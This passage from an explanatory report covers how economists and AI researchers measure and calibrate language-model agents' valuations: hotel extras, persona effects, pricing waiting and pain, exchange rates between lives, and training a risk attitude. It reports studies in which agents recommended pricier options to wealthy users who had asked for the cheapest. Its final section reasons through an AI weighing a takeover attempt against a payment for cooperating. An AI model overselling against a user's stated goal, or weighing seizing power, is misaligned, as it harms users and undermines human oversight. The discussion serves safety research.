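The largest values are less reliable than these checks suggest. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so no choice in the experiment could show directly that Llama would pay HK$1,874 for the club. That figure comes from extending the fitted straight line beyond that range. It supports the conclusion that Llama values the club highly, but not the exact amount.

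### Changing the words

The club was the only extra with a long description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description to a mention of access, the value Llama placed on club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both room orders, all three models' values fell by about half. Adding sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the value Gemini placed on it and more than quadrupled the other two models' values.

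Some of this is reasonable, since a club with breakfast is worth more than one that might not serve any. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, separated information from presentation more cleanly. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That price increase measures how much the sentence is worth to a seller.

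For GPT-4o, calling a pair of headphones a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a 13% price increase, or about $17 on a $130 pair. Most of the effect remained when the rival product had a neutral sentence of the same length. This isn't necessarily an error, since a popular product may well be better. But GPT-4o would also pay 22% more for headphones described as kept by nine in ten buyers than for headphones described as returned by one in ten, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller effect was 2% and the difference between the two descriptions was 8%.

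Buecheler and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as anyone's willingness to pay, because measuring that would require a particular user with a budget and a utility model. The percentages also depend on both how much a sentence influences the model and how sensitive the model is to price, so a higher figure for one model doesn't show that the sentence influences it more. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of the promoted headphones at more than double the price, most likely because it gives little weight to price. When two identical products differed in price by 10%, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

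### Changing the user

The persona, a short description of the user, had larger effects than the wording of the room description. When Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, the value Gemini placed on club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. GPT-4o's value rose to HK$12,730 and Llama's to HK$9,746.

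All six of Gemini's values rose, by factors of between 26 and 131, which suggests that they were divided by a weight on price that had shrunk almost to zero. An agent with almost no weight on price will buy nearly any extra a hotel offers, though this doesn't show that Gemini would really pay HK$92,562. The instruction partly justifies such spending because the user isn't paying, but the company is, and a designer has to decide whether the agent should count the company's money. Among the surveyed guests, business travellers would pay HK$513 for the club, only about a quarter more than the HK$411 leisure travellers would pay.

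When choosing for a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", Gemini always took the cheapest room, and GPT-4o and Llama did so in more than 95% of cases. Gemini's willingness to pay can't be estimated from these choices, because it never paid even the smallest price difference, HK$400, for any extra. Taking the cheapest room follows the instruction literally, but many students would pay a little more for a booking they could cancel, since losing the whole price would hurt them more than it would hurt a richer traveller.

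After three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the models' values for club access rose to 6 to 10 times the original. Those choices justify a much smaller increase. If someone pays HK$400 more for a room that differs only in having club access, the access is worth at least HK$400 to them, but the choice is no evidence that they would pay HK$4,000. Combining these examples with the business persona made Gemini prefer higher prices for their own sake.

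### Money for waiting, walking and pain

An assistant may also have to decide what its user should put up with for money. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or refuse offers on a user's behalf. In one scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment, has nothing else to do that day, and can get a partial refund by waiting in a comfortable room. The other scenarios involve walking to a different location, waiting for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, and taking a painful but harmless electric shock. The researchers varied the payment from 10 cents to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

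| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

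The price of an hour's wait differs by a factor of 55 between the lowest and highest models. At these rates, the 30 seconds saved by the office's first paperclip would be worth about 0.2 cents with Gemini and 9 cents with Claude. (This conversion is not in the paper, and an hour at work may be worth more than an hour on a free day.)

The models' relative values also differ, so a single conversion rate can't make them match. Claude requires a higher payment for an hour's wait than for a 5-kilometre walk, which takes about as long, while GPT-4o requires four times as much for the walk. In Cedro and colleagues' results, Gemini requires 13 times as much for the walk, although they describe GPT-4o as the only model that priced the two very differently.

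Some answers don't fit any sensible utility function. In at least one scenario, every model was reluctant to take free money, and some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often said the offer was suspicious, a common human reaction too. DeepSeek also tended to reject round sums such as €100. If more money is always at least as good as less, no utility curve can make €100 unacceptable and a slightly smaller sum acceptable.

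Small changes in the prompt also moved the price of an hour's wait. When the user wrote in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Llama accepted about €1 in English but refused anything under €1,000 in Chinese. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed many of the odd refusals but lowered every model's price, with Mixtral's falling from €7.95 to €0.55. Cedro and colleagues had no human participants, so their experiment measures how much prices vary between models and within each model, not how far they are from people's.

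### Whether newer models agree

All six of those models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones choose more consistently. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels, with each choice shown in two orders. Five models mostly took whichever hotel came first, whatever its price or quality. Among the others, more capable models tended to weight price and quality more strongly and consistently.

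Kireyev estimated what each model would pay for one more point of review score, on a ten-point scale, when a room costs $250. The estimates ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Even among three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they ranged from $107 for the full model to $222 for Mini and $500 for Nano. A company that switched to a smaller version to save on computing could therefore change what its customers book. On the same tasks, the full GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

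These figures are rates for a small improvement and can't always be applied to a whole point. They assume that a model responds to percentage changes in price, so each further dollar matters less as the price rises. Applied to a full point, Kireyev's formula implies that Phi-4 Mini would pay about $18,000 for the better room. The models' ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts, which Kireyev found to vary with the question format.

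*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found, in more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, that shopping agents respond far more strongly to prices than people do. When products had the same rating, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper one by 93 percentage points. But this strong response may only reflect consistent choices, and an agent can consistently apply a bad exchange rate.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position in a list also affected the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though differently for each model. The effect appeared even when the models received the products as data instead of as a picture of a web page. Experimenters can cancel much of this bias by showing each list in several orders, as Kireyev did, but a shopper's agent usually sees the list once, in an order that the seller or platform chose.

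### Which human value to match

Reusens and colleagues use the guests' averages only to give the models' values a familiar scale, not as correct answers. Kireyev calls the human benchmark "a distribution, not a number". Both points are reasons not to calibrate an agent by simply moving its values towards the guests' averages.

The averages also don't show that people value an extra much more when losing it than when gaining it. *Asymmetric preference in hotel room choice and implications on revenue management* (Masiero, Pan and Heo, 2016) reanalysed the choices of 651 of the 808 guests, using the room each was staying in as the starting point. Guests with a city view would pay HK$291 for a harbour view, while guests who already had the harbour view would want HK$1,336 to give it up. Guests weighed losing the view 2.7 times as heavily as gaining it, and a higher price 1.7 times as heavily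 as a lower one. Multiplying these two ratios gives the gap between the two amounts.

Gemini's value of HK$264 for the view is far below the survey's average of HK$771, but close to what a guest without the view would pay to get it. Whether Gemini undervalues the view therefore depends on whether the user already has it. If a regular guest already has the view, an agent that rebooks her in a cheaper room without it could save her HK$400 and still leave her worse off.

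Guests also differ in how much they would pay for a view. Masiero and colleagues' fitted model implies that about a quarter of guests without a harbour view would pay nothing to gain one. The paper does not report this share, which is calculated from its estimates. The sample came from a single hotel, and 38% of the guests had household incomes of at least US$9,000 a month, so the average may be a poor estimate even for other visitors to Hong Kong.

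An agent that knows nothing about its user should still start from the average. Suppose, for illustration, that one guest values the view at HK$1,500 and another at HK$42, which gives the survey's average of HK$771, and that the hotel charges HK$400. Booking the view for both gains the first guest HK$1,100 and costs the second HK$358, an average gain of HK$371, which is better than never booking it. An agent that knew each guest's value would book the view only for the first and gain HK$550 on average. Knowing which kind of guest it serves is therefore worth HK$179 a night, and a better estimate of the average would not provide that gain.

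### Learning one user's values

A personal agent may have a lot of information about its user, but it can use that information badly. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of invented users who all made the same requests, such as finding a flight for a meeting in Chicago. Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 per flight and $284 a month for health insurance.

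Such a gap isn't always a mistake. A dollar usually brings less utility to a richer person than to a poorer one, so an agent that serves both well should spend more on comfort for the richer one. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show whether users are better or worse off. But they do see a sign of overselling, because recommendations averaged $85 above the no-information level for wealthier users and only $51 below it for poorer ones. The cheapest flight cost $91, though, so prices had less room to fall than to rise.

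The evidence is much clearer when the user states a goal. Some agents still favoured expensive options for wealthy users who had asked for the cheapest. In one example, an agent that knew nothing about the user found a $91 economy ticket. When it had access to her inbox, it read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat. She might normally pay more for comfort, but she had said that price was what mattered on this trip.

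Blocking access to financial information reduced the gaps on flights, which had ranged from $92 to $198, to between −$1 and $17. But blocking employment information increased GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40%, because the agent relied more on the remaining financial details. Blocking financial information also prevents the agent from using it legitimately to allow for a user's budget, so a user who wants that would have to tell the agent how to do it.

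People's past choices can be better evidence of their preferences than their instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an agent that learned from people's earlier choices with one that followed their written descriptions of their preferences. About three quarters of participants conveyed their preferences at least as well through their choices as through their descriptions. Many didn't realise this, and those who handed their decisions to the instruction-following agent wrongly believed, on average, that it matched them better.

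An agent can also leave the final decision to the user. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. Their comments showed a preference for letting an AI do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. For the hotel, the agent could narrow the list to two rooms and ask whether the harbour view is worth HK$400 more. It could then book the room, knowing whether this user values the view at more or less than HK$400. Next time, it could use that answer instead of what the average guest would pay.

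## Exchange rates inside language models and attempts to set them

The hotel experiments put prices on everyday purchases, but language models also give fairly consistent answers about things nobody sells, such as whether to save more lives in one country or fewer in another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to such answers and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. That figure depends heavily on how the model's answers are converted into an exchange rate.

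### From forced choices to a curve

Each question described two outcomes and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. The main set had 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. These make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only a fraction, concentrating on pairs where the preference looked close. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order.

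They then assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution's curve for turning a gap into a probability. Unlike the discrete choice model for rustproof clips, this one lets each outcome have its own amount of noise. In the version of the paper for the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, against 50.3% for a program that answers at random.

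To get exchange rates, they used outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*" and fitted a logarithmic curve to each good's utilities:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Here *b* is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 is 0, and *a* sets how much utility rises when the quantity is multiplied. The curves usually fitted well, and the researchers dropped any good whose curve did not. Quantities *N* of good 1 and *M* of good 2 are worth the same when their utilities are equal, which gives

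*M* = e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*₂) × *N*^(*a*₁/*a*₂).

If both goods have the same *a*, the exponent on *N* is 1 and the exchange rate is the same at every quantity. Otherwise there is no single rate. Suppose *a* is 1 for the first good and 0.5 for the second, and *b* is 0 for both. Then *M* = *N*². (This example and the other calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.)

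| Units of good 1 | Equal amount of good 2 | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one rate per pair of goods. In a case like this, that rate would be an average of very different rates. Even if one country's *a* is only 10% higher than another's, the rate between their lives doubles as the number of lives goes from 1 to 1,000.

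The arbitrary unit cancels out of the rate, but the formula's exponential magnifies small errors. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. If *a* were 0.2, raising one country's *b* by 0.46, less than a tenth of that range, would change the rate from one-to-one to ten-to-one.

The curve also makes lives count unequally within a single country. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 lives saved to 2,000 adds the same utility as going from one to two. A designer who wanted every life to count equally would have to make utility linear in the number of lives saved, as well as remove the gaps between countries.

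### What the question meant

The headline rate comes from asking GPT-4o which of two descriptions it preferred, with A and B as the only permitted answers. Critics pointed out that the rate could be taken to mean that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person when advising an army, weight charities in that ratio, or accept ten times as many deaths among American factory workers. The experiment did not test any of these behaviours.

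One critic reran parts of the experiment with the published code. When GPT-4o-mini had to choose between one person being saved from a terminal illness and receiving $30, with the money listed second, it chose the money with 68% probability. Its explanation suggested that it was comparing two unrelated pieces of news, not deciding whether someone would die. With the options swapped, it nearly always chose saving the person. The critic then rewrote the options so that each stated who would live and who would die. GPT-4o-mini chose saving the person over the $30 more than 99.9% of the time in either order, and both it and GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between countries and between religions.

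The paper's first author replied that dollar amounts were near the bottom of the models' rankings, so they hardly affected the rates between lives. He also said the prompts deliberately asked about news relative to an assumed starting point, and that adding "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the results.

A model's answers can also depend on the starting point it assumes. News that an American has been cured of malaria implies that someone in America caught malaria, which might mean an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria implies much less, so a model could prefer it while valuing the two lives equally. The author replied that the actual questions were about terminal illnesses, which kill people everywhere, and so carried no such hint. Mazeika and colleagues concede that their prompts set no common baseline. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give little utility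 to news of a cure, so the utilities of different models are not perfectly comparable, although the team found little distortion in practice. The missing baseline is a serious gap for calibration, because the marginal utility of a good depends on how much of it there already is, and the prompts leave the model to guess that amount.

The paper's robustness checks reduce some of the worries about wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the request and placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But a correlation across many different outcomes mostly reflects large gaps in utility, such as the one between an asteroid and a kayak. The rates between countries depend on small gaps, which can change a lot without much effect on the correlation,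 so the checks are compatible with the critic's results.

The critic noticed another sign of noise: the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000. The author replied that comparing every pair usually put the sums in the right order, and that the less exhaustive method gave utilities that correlated at over 90% with the full comparison. That is good enough for a rough ranking of 500 outcomes, but less reassuring for using money as the anchor, because if the dollar amounts are out of order, everything measured against them will be mispriced.

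Independent checks have so far supported the rankings better than the exchange rates. Another reader tried a few dozen comparisons on two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and got orderings that looked consistent with the paper's. The author reported that the exchange rates came much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. He agreed that a model has no single utility function, and likened its values with and without reasoning to slow and fast thinking in people. A designer would then have to decide which set of values to calibrate, presumably the one the agent uses when it acts.

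### Reading a model's scores

A model's choices show the strength of a preference only indirectly, through how often the model makes them. With some models, researchers can also see the scores behind the choices. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, and then picks one at random, favouring high scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat these scores as a utility index in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*.

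The scores determine the choice between A and B by the same formula as in the rustproofing experiment. The size of the random term is the temperature, τ, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster prove that the match is exact. Researchers can read the scores directly in a model with public weights, whereas in an experiment on people they have to infer them from choices.

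Buchanan and Foster connect the scores to value by writing *u* = κ*V* + a constant, where *u* is the score, *V* is utility and κ converts utility into score units. Researchers who don't know the temperature τ can infer only the ratio κ/τ from the model's choices, as with the managers' weights and noise. At a temperature close to zero, the model picks the option with the higher score every time, so its choices show only how it ranks the options.

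Their experiment offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, a measure of risk, both in per cent. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The fitted utility was

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 11% and 30%. The two are equally good when β is 5/885, or about 0.0056. At their fitted values, GPT-4o (0.007) would choose the safe portfolio and GPT-4o mini (0.004) the risky one.

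β is a ratio of two fitted weights, so κ and τ cancel out of it, just as the noise cancelled out of the managers' willingness to pay, but they still affect the scores. Gemma 4 31B has a κ of 1.482 and Llama 3.1 8B has one of 0.039. With everything else in the formula equal, Gemma has an 81% chance of choosing the portfolio whose return is one percentage point higher, while Llama has only a 51% chance. The 38-fold difference in κ does not show that Gemma values money 38 times as much as Llama does.

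### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices behave like those of an agent with a utility function. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Preferences rarely went in circles: on a scale where 1 means never, the models scored between 0.857 and 1. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table has 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

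The models did much worse on tests of strength. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, at about 58 to 42, while GPT-4o chose one letter more than 99% of the time. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, because the portfolios are identical. But the bias could decide a choice between two portfolios that are nearly equally good, so Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and corrected for it.

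Mazeika and colleagues had found the same bias and interpreted it as a sign that a model which always answers A, or always answers B, is indifferent between the options. They averaged the choices over both orders, which counts such answers as an even split, and this improved the fitted utilities' predictions. But a strong bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose one option scores 1 point more than another, and whichever comes first gets 5 extra points. The better option then wins 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% when it comes second. The average is 51%, although without the bias the model would choose it 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster instead take half the difference between the score gaps in the two orders, (6 − 4)/2, which recovers the 1 point exactly.

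The other test of strength added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the originals. The odds between those two should have stayed the same, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The index for this test is 1 if the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change. No model reached 1, and Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. If Gemma had preferred one portfolio 99% of the time, such a change could lower that to 87%, which would keep the ranking the same but make the preference look much weaker.

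The index measures the change in scores, and a score point corresponds to much more return in some models than in others, so index values can't be compared directly across models. Dividing the change by κ converts it roughly into percentage points of return. The last column of the table shows the result, with each model's average treated as if it came from one comparison.

| Model | κ | β | Index (1 = no effect) | Effect in points of return |
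|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.122 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.301 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.802 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.920 | 4.1 |

Llama has the best index of all twelve models and Gemma 4 the worst, yet the irrelevant portfolio shifts Llama's preferences by more than twice as much return. Llama looks steadier only because all its scores are close together. (For GPT-4o and Claude, whose scores are not public, sampling error adds to the apparent effect.)

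An agent that only has to pick the best item on a list can tolerate these shifts because the order usually stays the same, but a calibrated agent cannot. Suppose the office agent values a batch of clips at 65 cents and a printer refill at 50, so it would accept up to 15 cents in extra costs to make the clips instead. If adding a pointless third job to the list widens that gap to 45 cents, the agent still makes clips, but it will also pay up to 45 cents extra for wire, three times what the clips' advantage is worth. Exchange rates are especially vulnerable because a rate is the point where two options are equally good, so any shift in the gap between them changes the rate.

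### What models say and what they do

Economists usually give more weight to what people choose than to what they say, because choosing one thing means giving up another. This distinction is less clear for language models. Mazeika and colleagues class their method, which gives models forced choices, as a test of stated preferences. They add that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly, although its forced choices imply that it does.

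They also tested whether the fitted utilities predict answers to open-ended questions. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum and checked whether it named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities capture more than a habit of choosing between A and B, although the models still named a different painting in a large share of cases.

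No painting was at risk, and a model could easily tell that from the question. The paper's first author argued that this matters little, because what a language model says is effectively what it does. This is plausible for a chatbot, but an agent that spends money works from long instructions, earlier messages and the results of its own actions, all of which could affect its choices more than the small wording changes that shifted the exchange rates between lives. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios and the bookings behind the hotel-room estimates were also imaginary. Together, these experiments show how closely the results of different ways of asking agree.

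Adjusting a model's exchange rates to correct its forced choices could bias its behavior in real tasks. Suppose a model's forced choices imply that a life in one country is worth ten in another, but the model treats the two countries equally when it divides a real aid budget. A designer who multiplied the second country's weight by ten would bias the budget toward that country. Designers therefore have to measure the trade-off in the task itself before adjusting it.

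### Training towards a target

If a model's values are wrong for a task, its developers can try to change them. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, and each voted for one of two outcomes. Training raised Llama's agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions.

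The test used new pairs of outcomes, but drew them from the same pool of 373, each of which appeared in about 55 training questions on average. It therefore mainly measured whether Llama had learned to rank familiar outcomes, although the researchers also report less political bias after training. The training target is also a problem for calibration, because Llama learned to choose each outcome as often as the citizens did, so a five-to-one vote about a kayak had the same effect on training as a five-to-one vote about a famine. Whitfill and Slocum found this flaw in training on win rates.

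Buchanan and Foster avoided that flaw by training on the size of the gap. They chose a target value β* and adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to minimise the average of

(actual score gap − κ(Δμ − β*Δ*R*))²,

where Δμ is the difference in return between the two portfolios and Δ*R* is the difference in σ² + μ². They trained one version to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be moderately averse, then tested both on portfolio pairs left out of training.

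| | Before training | Nearly neutral | Moderately averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target β | – | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Measured β | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Measured κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Index for irrelevant options | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The measured values are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets, based on the standard errors printed in the paper. Both targets therefore lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper says they lie within them. The misses are tiny in practice, amounting to at most 0.06 percentage points of return even between portfolios whose values of σ² + μ² differ by 1,000.

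Training also made the preferences steadier, even though the index fell from 0.920 to 0.800 in the moderately averse version. Converted into return as before, the effect of an irrelevant portfolio shrank from about 4 percentage points to 0.6 in that version and to 0.1 in the nearly neutral one. The trained models also split their choices almost evenly between identical portfolios.

The result is the most precise calibration of a language model's values in this literature, but it covers a narrow range. The test pairs came from the same grid of returns and risks as the training pairs, in a similar format. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether preferences measured this way persist when a model reasons at length, receives fuller instructions or makes decisions outside investing. Like the office's value for paperclips, the formula rises to a peak and then falls. With β at 0.0045, the peak comes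 at a return of 111%, and any further profit lowers the utility. Because returns are percentages, the formula also doesn't account for the amount at stake, so the same β would make the model as cautious with a week's stationery money as with a pension.

### Agents that are satisfied with less

Some AI safety researchers have proposed training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility in resources, to reduce the risk that an AI whose goals differ from ours tries to seize power. Such an AI might try if it expected to gain enough. But if extra resources soon added little to its utility, it could prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of controlling everything.

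The argument depends on where the utility curve flattens. Suppose an AI can either accept $1 million for cooperating or attempt a takeover that has a 10% chance of bringing it $1 trillion and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Let *w* be its wealth in millions of dollars.

| Utility of wealth | Payment | Takeover attempt | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 1 | 100,000 | Takeover |
| ln(1 + *w*) | 0.69 | 1.38 | Takeover |
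| 1 − e^(−*w*) | 0.63 | 0.10 | Payment |
| 1 − e^(−*w*/1,000) | 0.001 | 0.10 | Takeover |

A logarithmic curve, like those that fitted GPT-4o's answers, is not enough, because it never levels off. The curve in the third row levels off within a few million dollars. The curve in the last row has the same shape but levels off at a thousand times as much money, so the payment is far too small. Designers would have to define the curve in dollars, or in whatever else the AI values, and then offer a payment large enough for that curve.

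Even with the right curve, the AI has to believe that it will be paid. If it thought it had only a 10% chance of receiving the $1 million, cooperating would be worth 0.06, less than the takeover attempt. A strong aversion to risk would also make an AI more likely to attempt a takeover if it expected that to be the safer way to secure its first million.

Buchanan and Foster's experiment shows that training can install a risk attitude, but only for choices between a user's investments. Nobody can safely test a takeover decision in the same way, and Rabin's theorem gives a reason not to extend a curve fitted to small stakes to enormous ones. The AI would also have to keep this attitude out of its work for other people. A model that is cautious about its own resources should still buy shares for a client who is young, well paid and willing to take the risk.
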